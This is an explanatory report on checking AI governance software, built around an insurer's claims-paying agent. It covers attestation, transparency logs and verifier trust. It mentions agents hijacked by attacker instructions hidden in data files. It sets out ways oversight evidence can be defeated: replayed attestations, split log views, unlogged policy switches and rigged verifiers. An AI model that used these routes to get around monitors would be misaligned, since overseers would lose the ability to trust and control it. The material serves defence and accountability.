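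Another approach is to attest what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for AI agents on shared supercomputers. It addresses agents that hold valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions, which might come from a data file. Each agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour, such as which files it may read, which tools it may use and how much data it may send out. A program on each machine records the agent's actions and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or stop the agent.

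AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that its developers implemented, typically in under a second when it gathered evidence every second. It raised no false alarms on the legitimate tasks they tried. Checking against the permitted limits alone detected 75% of the attacks. Detecting the rest required matching them against patterns of known attacks, which a new attack might not fit. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a small set of attacks.

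An insurer could use the same approach to cap an agent's total payments per claimant, which would stop the series of 490-dollar payments. However, Li and colleagues assume that whoever runs the computers is honest and that nobody has compromised the verifier. The reinsurer can't assume that about the insurer, so it would also need hardware attestation of the monitoring software. Someone also has to write the profile, or AEGIS can use a language model to infer it from a description of the task. If the profile is too permissive, harmful behaviour will pass as compliant.

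| Gap | Example from the insurer | Further evidence that would close or narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement leaves out some settings | The server loads the payment limit from an unmeasured file after start-up | A list of every input to the layer, with a measurement of each one that affects decisions |
| The hash covers contents but not their role | Someone renames two files, and the agent's limit becomes 5,000 dollars | A hash of the complete package, including file names and purpose |
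| The firmware reports its own patch level | Flawed old firmware claims to be up to date | The manufacturer's certificate for the signing key |
| The evidence or the approval is out of date | A server presents a signed approval of version 42 after its withdrawal | A nonce, an expiry date and a current revocation list |
| Nobody can connect the image to its source code | An engineer hides a change in the compiled governance layer | A reproducible build that an outsider has repeated |
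| The settings change after the check | The server attests version 41 at 9:00 and pays under version 42 at 9:06 | A policy hash in each signed decision, computed from the copy that the layer used |
| Someone has extracted a chip's key | The insurer signs false reports with the key of a processor it bought | A list of approved chips, and inspection of who has physical access to them |
| A request bypasses the layer | An old batch program pays claims directly | A bank rule that requires the layer's signature, and a comparison of the ledger with the decision log |
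| The approved policy is a bad one | Ten payments of 490 dollars go to one fraudster under version 41 | Formal analysis of stated properties, limits on behaviour over time, and loss figures |

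## How can a record of past policy versions be protected from rewriting?

Suppose that in October the insurer and its reinsurer dispute an 1,800-dollar claim that the agent paid at 14:05 on 3 March. An investigator needs to know which payment limit applied at that minute, who approved it, and whether the insurer made the record then or after the dispute began. The insurer can make its record very hard to rewrite by regularly giving outsiders a short cryptographic summary of it. If the insurer later changed the record, it would no longer match the summaries they kept, although the summaries cannot reveal an entry that the insurer never made.

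### Why a version-control repository isn't enough

Most companies would look first for an old policy in a version-control repository, which keeps every past version of a set of files. In Git, the most widely used system, each saved change is called a commit and contains the author's name, a date, a hash that covers the files, and the hash of the previous commit. Changing an earlier commit therefore changes its hash and the hash of every commit after it.

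Git's hashes expose a rewrite only if somebody has kept the old ones to compare. Git has ordinary commands for rebuilding a history from any point, which engineers use to tidy up their work. It also takes the author's name and the date from the engineer's own computer, so she can create a commit in October and date it 3 March. The rebuilt repository passes Git's integrity checks because its hashes are consistent. A signature from the head of claims is harder to fake, but the head of claims could sign the replacement herself, and the signature's date would again come from her own computer.

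A reinsurer that had copied the hash of the newest commit on the evening of 3 March would detect the rewrite at once. Publishing the repository, as xAI did with Grok's prompts, makes it more likely that someone has such a copy, but the owner can usually still replace the history on the public site.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

A hash-chained log applies the same idea to a list of entries. For each new policy version, the insurer adds an entry $e_i$ with the hash of the policy file, the version number, the time it takes effect and the approver's signature. It then computes

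$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

which is how a TPM updates its register during measured boot. If the reinsurer stores the latest value every evening, the insurer can't alter any entry up to that evening without producing a different value. The policy file should also contain a long random number. Without one, a competitor who knew the file's layout could hash it with every plausible limit until one matched the log.

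A chain is slow to check because the investigator needs every later entry to confirm that one from March belongs under today's value. That is manageable for policy versions, but a log of the agent's decisions might have a million entries, most of them about other customers.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. Take a log with eight entries, the third of which approves version 41. The log software hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_8$, hashes neighbouring results together to get $h_{12}$, $h_{34}$ and so on, and continues until one hash, the root, covers everything. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the insurer gives the investigator the entry and the three hashes $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. She hashes the entry to get $h_3$ and computes

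$$h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

If the result equals the root she already has, the entry is in the log. (Real logs also put a different marker in front of entries and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

A proof for a log of $n$ entries needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For about a million entries ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576), that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof.

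The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the reinsurer saved the root, $h_{1234}$, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the insurer sends $h_{5678}$, and the reinsurer combines the two hashes and checks that the result matches the new root. If somebody had since changed the third entry, it would not match. When the old size isn't a power of two, the proof needs more hashes, but still only a few dozen for a very large log.

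The insurer regularly sends out a signed summary with the number of entries, the root and the time. An entry covered by the summary that the reinsurer received at 14:00 on 3 March must have existed by then. If the insurer sends summaries every three hours, it could still backdate an entry by up to three hours, so more frequent summaries are better.

The investigator needs every policy entry up to 14:05 to establish which version applied then. An inclusion proof for version 41 isn't enough, because version 42 might have replaced it at 13:30. If the insurer keeps policy versions in a separate log, the investigator can read them all, recompute the root and confirm that the list matches the summary.

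### Two histories for two readers

The insurer could also keep two logs, one showing version 41 in force on 3 March and the other showing version 42. It could then send summaries of one log to the reinsurer and of the other to a regulator. If the insurer only adds entries to each log and never changes existing ones, every proof that either reader requests will pass. Engineers call this a split view, or equivocation.

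The two readers can expose it by comparing their signed summaries. If the summaries cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the two signatures prove to anyone that the insurer's key signed incompatible histories. If the summaries cover different numbers of entries, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the insurer won't be able to produce.

The reinsurer and the regulator may never speak to each other, so some logs use witnesses. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last summary it signed and signs a new one only with proof that the log has grown from the old one. Readers reject any summary without enough witness signatures. Witnesses don't need to see the entries, so the insurer can keep its policies private.

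How many signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, but a dishonest one can sign both. With $n$ witnesses and a requirement of $k$ signatures, the insurer needs at least

$$2k - n$$

dishonest witnesses to get both histories accepted. With five witnesses and a requirement of three, a single dishonest one is enough: the four honest witnesses split two and two, and the dishonest one signs for both sides. Requiring four signatures raises the number to three, but then the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

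### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Public logs of this kind became important on the web after a security failure in 2011. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate to confirm that a particular public key belongs to that site. The certificate is signed by a company called a certificate authority. An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one for Google's sites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

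DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google. That certificate was found only in late August, after an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. DigiNotar's logs weren't a reliable record of what the intruder had issued, because they were generally kept on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT, which investigated, found evidence of tampering. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

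Google engineers published Certificate Transparency as an experimental specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and Chrome has required evidence of logging for new certificates since 2018. This makes it harder for a certificate authority to secretly issue a certificate that works in Chrome. In 2015 Google used the logs to find that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

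Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent false certificates, and it helps detect them only if somebody reads the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until other people raised the matter in September 2025. An insurer's log would also be of little use if the reinsurer never checked new policy entries.

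Browsers still trust log operators to some extent. To avoid delaying a new certificate, an operator usually signs a promise to add it to the log soon. Sachde points out that browsers don't check every promise against the log. They require two promises instead, which protects users unless the operators collude. Apple forbids the operators of logs it accepts from showing conflicting versions of their trees to different parties, but the rule deters them only if somebody compares the versions.

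### A standard for logging signed statements

Google's *Transparent Logging* describes how Trillian, an open-source project, extends the method from certificates to any kind of data. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been working on a common format called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust).

The main SCITT document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), appeared in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It describes a process similar to notarisation. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service.

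Several issuers can make statements about the same subject. The insurer could register version 41, the head of claims could register her approval, and an outside firm could register a review, all under one identifier for the claims policy. Issuers can encrypt the content of their statements. They can also register the same statement with a second service, so the record doesn't depend on one operator.

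The architecture requires services to be able to prove that a statement is in the log, but it makes consistency proofs optional. An investigator who wants to know that entries have only been added to the log should therefore check that the chosen service offers them. Birkholz and colleagues also leave open how participants notify each other of changes. They acknowledge that transparency doesn't prevent an issuer from lying, but it makes the issuer accountable because the false statement stays on record with a signature.

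RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. It covers only software supply chains, although it says the method should work elsewhere. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a companion document on programming interfaces was with the publication editors in late November 2026. The steering group was due to consider one of the receipt formats on 17 December.

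The same page lists 39 related documents, many of them proposals for recording what AI agents do. Their titles mention receipts for agents' actions, records of refusals, and a way to link a decision to an independent evaluation of the policy. These are individual submissions that the working group has not adopted. An insurer could use SCITT to log policy versions now, but it would have to define for itself what a policy entry contains.

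### The logs behind Apple's and Meta's AI services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too large for an iPhone to process. In *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple promises to publish measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers with a measurement in the log can read it. Software that Apple hasn't logged therefore can't process requests, unless someone defeats the attestation or the device's own check.

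Apple publishes the log and promises to publish the software images within 90 days of their log entries. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list releases, download them and check that the log is consistent. Apple would therefore find it hard to remove an old release unnoticed, though researchers might have to wait up to 90 days to find out what a new one does.

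In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. Apple keeps this record to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks, but like Meta's list of enrolled chips, it could also help protect against the use of extracted keys. Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026).

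Apple's 2024 description of the log lists the operating system, applications and other executable code, but not system prompts or policy settings. A log of code may include settings built into the software, but it wouldn't let an outsider identify a change to a rule, which the investigator needs to do.

Meta's log for Private Processing comes closer to a history of governance configuration. It has a separate category for system prompts, and others for items such as a list of trending topics. The log holds only hashes of the prompts, but it could still be useful in a dispute. If a court ordered Meta to produce the prompt from 3 March, Meta couldn't substitute a milder one, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the log. Any weakness in the hash also weakens the log, such as the flaw that let someone swap file names without changing the hash.

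Cloudflare runs this log, not Meta. Before a release, Meta sends the hash to Cloudflare, which adds a timestamp and returns a signature that the user's phone later checks. Cloudflare also numbers the entries in sequence and lets outsiders fetch the latest ones. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, this is a simple log and not a Merkle tree. To know that nobody has rewritten it, an outsider must apparently trust Cloudflare or keep copies of the entries.

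Google's Private AI Compute also has a transparency log, which NCC Group (2025) examined as part of a wider review.

Even Meta's log wouldn't always identify the prompt behind a particular answer. The log shows when each prompt was added, and entries eventually expire, but several unexpired prompts could be available at once. The server's attestation identifies the prompts it has loaded, so finding the prompt depends on somebody keeping that attestation. In April 2025 Meta promised users an in-app record of their requests and of how the phone set up each secure session, which could serve this purpose.

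### Tying a decision to a policy version

A policy hash in each signed decision record narrows the gap between check and use, and also links the decision to an entry in the policy log. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) builds a system around such links. Each task has a contract, identified by its hash, that specifies who may act, what they may do, which policy applies and for how long. Every event in the agent's record contains the contract's hash, the decision, a hash of the input, the hash of the previous event, a sequence number and a signature.

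To trace the 1,800-dollar payment, the investigator would proceed as follows:

1. She finds the payment event and follows its reference to the decision that allowed it.
2. She uses the contract's hash to retrieve the contract, and the policy's hash to find the matching version in the policy log.
3. She checks that the decision came before the payment, and that the contract was valid and unrevoked at that moment.
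4. She reruns the policy on the recorded input to see whether it gives the same decision.

In Rhodes and Kang's approach, revoking a policy version does not invalidate what it allowed earlier. If the insurer withdrew version 42 at 16:00, a payment that the version allowed at 14:05 remains valid in the record, which is the right result for an investigator who wants to know what applied then. The component that keeps the record, not the agent, supplies the time. If the insurer runs that component, outsiders still have to trust the insurer's clock, and the summaries they received on 3 March limit how far the insurer could misstate the times.

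The reruns work only if the insurer has saved everything that influenced the decision, including documents the agent retrieved and replies from other services. The events take up about 1.1 kilobytes for a typical task after compression. The saved inputs could take up ten to a hundred times as much and may contain personal data that the insurer would rather not keep.

Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the system, and tested a prototype on one computer. In 10,000 trials they altered, reordered or deleted events, and in another 10,000 they carried out actions that had skipped the policy check. Their checker rejected every faulty record. They say this follows from the design and confirms only that the mechanism works. The actions that skipped the check were also still in the record, so the checker could detect the missing approval.

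### Entries that nobody made

Suppose that on 3 March somebody loaded version 42 for six minutes, paid one claim and logged neither event. Every hash in the log would be correct, every witness would have signed, and the investigator would conclude that version 41 applied all day. Rhodes and Kang make this limit explicit in their security proof. An attacker's chance of getting a false record accepted is at most

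$$\text{negligible} + \epsilon_{tc} + \epsilon_{dep} + \epsilon_{clock},$$

where $\epsilon_{tc}$ is the chance that an action escapes the record, $\epsilon_{dep}$ the chance of an undeclared input and $\epsilon_{clock}$ the chance of a clock failure. Stronger cryptography reduces only the part that is already negligible. The other terms depend on how the company runs its systems, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them.

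The best protection is to require a log entry before any action can be taken. In Rhodes and Kang's design, one component holds the only credentials that can change anything, and it must have a signed acknowledgement from the log before it acts, though a leaked password defeats this. Meta's Private Processing applies a similar condition to settings. Its servers load a prompt only after checking the proof that the prompt is in the log. If the insurer's attested layer rejected any policy file without a receipt from the log, the six-minute switch would either leave an entry or fail.

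Other parties can also require receipts before they act. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the central hub issues a signed receipt for each completed action, and the rules for a later action can require that receipt. The insurer's bank could likewise require a log receipt before it pays. A claimant who gets a receipt with her decision can later prove that the entry existed, even if the insurer's log no longer contains it. But receipts cover only the actions for which someone thought to require them.

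Requiring receipts means a log outage stops payments. Apple requires the certificate logs it accepts to be available 99% of the time, which would still allow about seven hours of outage in a 30-day month. The insurer could use a second log or, as browsers do, accept a log's signed promise to add the entry later. Somebody then has to check that the log kept its promise.

Sequence numbers expose some omissions. If the log has decisions 7,001, 7,002 and 7,004, the insurer has to explain what happened to 7,003. This works only if a component that the insurer can't secretly alter assigns each number before anyone chooses what to log, and before any rule that drops decisions from the log, such as those Open Policy Agent offers, is applied. Otherwise the insurer can renumber the remaining entries. Entries missing from the end of the log leave no gap, so the component should also report its latest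 number at regular intervals, even when there is nothing new.

Finally, the investigator can compare the log with the bank's ledger, as she would to find payments that bypassed the layer. She has to start with payments in the ledger and look for the matching log entries. If she starts from the log instead, she can find false entries but not unlogged payments. Refused claims are harder to check because no money moves. For those she would have to start with the claimants' own letters and emails, and a claimant whom the agent wrongly turned away by telephone may have kept no record.

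## Who verifies the verifier?

A reinsurer that accepts a verifier's result depends on the verifier instead of the insurer's word. The verifier is also software, with its own settings and an operator who can change them. If it is wrong, the reinsurer may receive a properly signed statement that the server has version 41 loaded while the agent is paying claims under version 42.

### What the reinsurer takes on trust

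The reinsurer relies on the verifier's code, keys, reference values, and rules for judging evidence, and on the people who run it. An error in any one of these can let version 42 through, even if the hardware in the insurer's server works correctly.

| What the reinsurer trusts | What goes wrong | How version 42 passes as version 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's code | It never compares the nonce in the evidence with the one it sent | The insurer replays last week's evidence, from version 41 |
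| The key that signs results | A thief copies it | The thief signs "version 41" without checking anything |
| The list of hardware keys that the verifier accepts | The list includes a key that the insurer keeps in ordinary software | The insurer signs $h_{41}$ itself, whatever the server has loaded |
| The reference values | Somebody enters $h_{42}$ as the hash of version 41 | The server correctly reports $h_{42}$, and it matches |
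| The judging rules | They require the approved governance software but ignore the policy hash | Any policy file passes |
| The operator | The operator checks a spare server that the insurer keeps on version 41 | The servers that handle claims run version 42 |

Ordinary mistakes are probably most likely in the reference values, because somebody has to add one for every new policy version, while the code and keys may stay the same for months. A fault in the judging rules may last longer. If a rule checks too little, every server passes and nobody has a reason to investigate.

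Research on attestation often assumes that the verifier can be trusted. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, assumes that the verifier judges correctly and leaves a compromised one out of scope, but the fault Sokolov found was in the verifier.

### A missing comparison in Project Veraison

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier with a separate module, called a scheme, for each kind of hardware. Sokolov, a researcher at the Tyche Institute in Tallinn, wanted to use it to check evidence about an AI agent's actions. The evidence was a TPM-signed report in which one register depended on a hash of the action's outcome.

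Sokolov had earlier written a small checker for such reports that could give four verdicts, including "expired" for an old report sent again. Veraison gave the expected answers for a good report, a report with a different outcome and a report with one altered byte, but it had no counterpart to "expired". A search of the scheme's source code showed that this was because the code checked the TPM's signature and the register values but not the nonce.

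The omission was easy to overlook because Veraison generates a new nonce for each session and copies it into the signed result. A reader who sees a new nonce beside a positive verdict may assume that the TPM signed that nonce. At the insurer, one old report from version 41 would keep passing after a switch to version 42, until the reference value or the TPM's key changed.

Sokolov read the code of five schemes. The two for TPMs omit the comparison, while the other three, including one for AMD's protected machines, make it. Sokolov ran only one of the TPM schemes, using an emulated TPM. The emulation matters little, since the scheme would not check a real TPM's nonce either. This is one author's work, but anyone can check the main claim in Veraison's public code. Sokolov reports no case of anyone exploiting the omission.

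The fix is one line of code that passes the TPM's nonce to the judging rules, and a short rule that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a report in its own session and rejected the identical report in a later one. Sokolov notified the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that passes the nonce on and adds tests for replayed reports, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the comparison rule, so operators who use the scheme should confirm that their own rules compare the two nonces.

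Sokolov's rule repairs the overall verdict by turning it into a rejection, but it leaves the separate score for the machine's software positive. If the reinsurer's program reads only that score, it will still accept the replay.

### Evidence that names its own checker

Each type of hardware produces evidence in its own format, so a verifier needs a module to read each one. The evidence may come from an attacker. Trustee, another open-source verifier, has 11 of these modules. They run inside the verifier, so a flaw in one could let an attacker forge results for every type of hardware.

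*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) moves this code out of the verifier and into a separate component in WebAssembly, a format originally designed for running untrusted code in web browsers. The evidence identifies which component to use, and the verifier fetches it, hashes it and runs it in a sandbox. The sandbox keeps the component away from the verifier's signing key and limits how much it can compute. A component without a trusted signature gets no network access.

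An insurer could supply a component that always returns "version 41". To guard against this, the verifier includes the component's hash and its signer's public key in the signed result. The judging rules can then reject any component that the reinsurer hasn't approved. The verifier must also choose those rules without input from the component. Otherwise, a malicious component could mislabel its evidence as coming from an Intel chip, and the verifier would judge it by Intel's reference values.

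The reinsurer can approve either one exact component, by its hash, or anything a particular company signs. Approving a hash prevents a return to an older, faulty version, but the reinsurer has to update its rules whenever the component changes. If it approves a signer, the signer decides which versions are good. The verifier then has to enforce expiry dates and check for withdrawn signatures, or an attacker could present an old component with a known flaw.

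The reinsurer still has to trust the verifier's main program, the judging rules, the companies that sign components, and the software that runs the sandbox. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues mention two faults in the sandbox's compiler, from 2021 and 2023, that could have let code escape. They also acknowledge that TrustMee can't detect a mistake in an approved component. The component compares the nonce, so one with Veraison's omission would also accept a replay, although the damage would be limited to one type of hardware.

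TrustMee could be useful for governance settings because a component can report what a policy contains. The researchers built one for a file that controls which programs a protected machine may run. Trustee gives its judging rules only a hash of that file, while the TrustMee component checks the file's fixed part against a list of approved templates and reports the values that vary. A component for the insurer could similarly report "limit: 500", and the reinsurer could accept any limit up to 500 dollars without approving a new hash each time the limit changes. But the component would have to read the file correctly, which comparing hashes doesn't require.

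In tests, TrustMee verified evidence from Intel hardware 3% to 7% faster than Trustee's existing Intel modules, mainly because it used a different library. It took 3.67 times as long for AMD evidence, but having the verifier do the cryptography outside the sandbox reduced the extra time to less than 3 milliseconds.

### Attesting the verifier

If a second verifier checks the first, someone has to check the second, and so on. In practice, the regress ends when the reinsurer can check something for itself or decides to accept an assumption. Several methods can make that assumption smaller or easier to test.

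One option is to run the verifier in a trusted execution environment and have the hardware attest it. The reinsurer's own computer checks the signature and compares one measurement with the hash of the verifier the reinsurer approved. This is simpler than checking the insurer's servers, because the verifier's code changes much less often than the insurer's policies. The check also protects against an operator who replaces the verifier with a program that always approves.

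Attestation shows which code the verifier is running, but not whether that code is correct. A copy of Veraison that ignored the nonce would still have a valid attestation. The measurement must also cover the reference values and the rules for judging evidence, or the operator could load $h_{42}$ after the check. If the insurer's server and the verifier run on the same make of processor, one flaw or extracted key might compromise both.

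Two verifiers can't prove their integrity by attesting each other, because an altered pair could send the same reports as an unaltered one. At least one measurement has to reach a checker outside the pair.

### Several verifiers and their shared mistakes

The reinsurer could instead ask several verifiers and accept the server only if they all agree. Suppose there are three, and each misses a wrong configuration 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

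$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 0.0125%, which is one fault in 8,000.

Shared causes undo most of this gain, as they did for the insurer's monitor. Suppose that a tenth of each verifier's misses come from a cause that misleads all three at once. The shared cause alone produces a miss $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of the time. The remaining 4.5% are still independent, so the total is approximately

$$0.005 + 0.045^3 \approx 0.0051.$$

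About 0.5% of faults now get past all three verifiers, roughly forty times as many as before. Adding seven more verifiers with the same shared weakness would leave that rate at 0.5%. Halving the shared weakness would reduce it to about 0.26% without adding any verifiers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is a University of Oxford report on how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It includes a similar calculation, in which a cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both, provided the two mechanisms are fully independent.

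That condition is hard to meet. Three verifiers from different companies might all get their reference values from the insurer, use the same cryptographic library or implement the same ambiguous sentence in a standard. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues suggest that Veraison could also run TrustMee's components, which would avoid writing the same code twice. But two verifiers that run the same component will share any errors in it.

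Sokolov's work includes a good and a bad example of double-checking. The missing comparison came to light because Veraison's results differed from those of a checker that Sokolov had built separately. Sokolov also wrote another program to confirm one of Veraison's positive results, but it checked only the signature and the register values, as Veraison did, so it would have confirmed a replayed report too.

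Requiring every verifier to agree also produces more false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects a good server 1% of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 3% of the time. A majority vote reduces false alarms to about 0.03%, but the chance of missing a fault rises to about 0.7%, even if the verifiers' mistakes are independent. The reinsurer could investigate after one rejection and suspend its cover only after two.

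Harack and colleagues suggest recording traffic inside a data centre with three separately designed devices, one from each side and one from a credible third party. All three compute cryptographic commitments to the same data, and a mismatch alerts everyone. The insurer, the reinsurer and an outside firm could each supply a verifier in the same way. Each would also need its own source for the approved policy's hash, such as a copy received directly from the head of claims.

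### Checks that anyone can repeat

A verifier's mistake is easier to find if other people can repeat its work. For each result, the verifier would publish the signed evidence, the nonce, the hardware certificate, the reference values and the rules it applied. Anyone could then recompute the result. Sokolov did much of this by releasing the evidence that Veraison received, the results it returned and the program for rechecking them. Witnesses to a log can confirm that published records haven't changed, but they don't normally check whether the verifier judged the evidence correctly.

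Freshness is harder to recheck after the event. A later reader can confirm that the nonce in the evidence matches the one in the verifier's records, but not that the verifier chose it that morning. A dishonest verifier could have given the insurer the nonce a week earlier. One solution is to derive the nonce from a random number that an independent service publishes at a known time. The hardware can't have signed the evidence before then. If the evidence also goes into a transparency log straight away, the log entry shows the latest time the hardware could have signed it.

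Published evidence might reveal which software the insurer runs and how many servers it has. The insurer could show the evidence only to selected readers, as long as at least one of them has a reason to find mistakes.

Anyone repeating the whole check also needs to know that the verifier's running program was built from the source code they have read. This requires a reproducible build, which WhatsApp's software image lacked. The developers have to publish the source code and the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, so that several people can compile the program and compare their hashes with the one the hardware reports.

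Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. The compiler may insert the date or the name of a folder on the developer's computer, or it may process files in a different order each time. Developers have to remove all of these differences, because even one changes the hash and could hide a deliberate change. The builders should also get their compilers from different places, since a compiler altered like Thompson's could put the same trap-door into every copy.

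A reproducible build helps only if somebody checks the source code for errors. Veraison's code was already public, and its schemes for other hardware contained the comparison that the TPM schemes lacked. Sokolov noticed the difference after trying a case that Veraison should have rejected. The insurer and the reinsurer could therefore keep a shared set of evidence that the verifier should reject, including a replay, a wrong policy hash and an unknown hardware key, and test every new version against it.

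### A small proof checker

The trusted part can be much smaller if another program does the difficult work and produces a proof. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. The program that finds the factors may be complicated and full of errors, but its user needs to trust only the multiplication.

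The same approach works for the solver that checks whether version 41 can ever permit an unapproved payment above 500 dollars. Solvers are large programs and can be wrong. But a solver can write out its reasoning:

1. Suppose that version 41 permits some claim for more than 500 dollars without a handler's approval.
2. Version 41 permits a claim only if the amount is 500 dollars or less, or a handler has approved it.
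3. The amount is more than 500 dollars, so a handler must have approved the claim.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so no such claim exists.

A proof checker can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule without knowing how the solver found the proof. A program that does only this can be short enough for people to read and analyse completely, as Anderson asked of a reference monitor. If the solver makes a mistake, the checker should reject its proof.

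Cryptographic proofs extend the idea to computations on somebody else's machine. The insurer could prove that a policy with hash $h_{41}$, applied to a particular insurance claim, gives the answer "refer to a handler". With a zero-knowledge proof, it could do so without revealing the policy or the claim. Harack and colleagues hold that trusting a digital claim generally means trusting all the hardware and software beneath it, but they make an exception for some cryptographic proofs. Anyone checking such a proof has to trust only their own computer and its checking program.

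The reinsurer must also check that the proven statement is the one it cares about. The four-line argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the server has loaded version 41. The cryptographic proof covers the claim's recorded amount, which somebody could have entered as 180 dollars instead of 1,800. A small checker can reduce the risk of mistakes in the reasoning, but the reinsurer still needs a hardware measurement and the bank's ledger to connect that reasoning to the payment.

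### Inspection equipment in arms control

Arms-control negotiators face a version of this problem in which neither side trusts the other. An inspector may need to confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead. A radiation detector could help, but its full readings might reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The host country therefore needs to know that the equipment reveals only an agreed yes or no, and the inspector needs to know that a "yes" comes from a real measurement rather than from equipment the host has rigged.

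Whichever side supplies the equipment, the other will suspect it. One solution is for both sides to design a simple device together and make several identical copies. The inspector chooses one at random for the measurement and takes the others apart. The copy that has measured a warhead stays with the host, because it might have stored secret information.

Suppose the host has rigged one of ten copies of the device. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. The inspector has a 10% chance of picking the rigged copy and a 90% chance of finding it among the other nine, provided that taking it apart exposes the change. If the host rigged all ten, the inspector would be certain to find the change under the same condition. The inspector might still miss a flaw hidden inside a chip that every copy uses, which is a reason to keep the device simple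 and buy its parts from sources that neither side controls.

Harack and colleagues apply the same principle to data centres and call it mutual verification. Both states review the code that will check for compliance. Confidential computing then lets each state confirm that this code is running while keeping its own data secret. The hardware needs separate checks because a state with unrestricted physical access to it could defeat any controls inside. Inspectors would examine the equipment during installation and repairs, at random times, and in response to specific suspicions. Between visits, cameras and other sensors would watch for tampering without recording what the chips compute.

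Their design would use two such data centres, one in the state under inspection and one in neutral territory for the sensitive checks. Harack and colleagues say that no existing system fully achieves their goal of letting a state keep its computations secret while proving exactly what they were. They think existing hardware could come close, and that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

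Secret tests bring the regress back. The inspecting state wants to hide its tests of an AI model so that the other side can't prepare for them. But a hidden test might also be used to spy, for example by revealing whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The state under inspection therefore wants to check the tests, and the inspecting state may then worry about what those checks reveal. Harack and colleagues suggest neutral assessors, public programs for checking tests, and comparisons between tests from different countries, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

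The insurer has a milder form of the same worry. Its policy file may contain the thresholds at which it starts to suspect fraud, and it wouldn't want them to leak. It could agree to a jointly reviewed verifier that returns only "yes" or "no", but even this would leak too much if the reinsurer could choose any question. The reinsurer could ask whether a threshold is above 4,096 dollars, then above 2,048 or 6,144 depending on the answer, and so on. It could find any whole-dollar threshold between 1 and 8,192 with 13 questions, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. The two companies should therefore agree on the questions in advance, and the verifier should reject all others.

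### A new field, or ordinary software assurance?

In July 2026, three people on Futurium, a European Commission public forum, discussed whether checking governance software should become its own field. Their posts were personal and don't represent the Commission's views.

Shuqin Amberg opened the discussion with the post *Frontier Questions 001* (2026). Amberg argues that governance software increasingly produces the evidence on which other people rely, so its own correctness matters. The software may contain errors, change over time and have different settings at different organisations. Researchers already test AI models extensively, and Amberg asks whether "governance runtime verification" could become a discipline alongside model testing. The post leaves the question open and doesn't propose a method.

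Remy Wehrung replied on 16 July that governance software should be open to independent checking but doesn't need a new discipline. A separate verification layer would also need checking, and each addition gives attackers another target. Wehrung would treat the software like an operating system's core or a cryptographic module and apply existing security standards, such as Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Wehrung also asks for reproducible builds, open-source code under neutral organisations, and public funding. Paul Fan, whose company sells governance software, agreed the next day that this was applied systems engineering.

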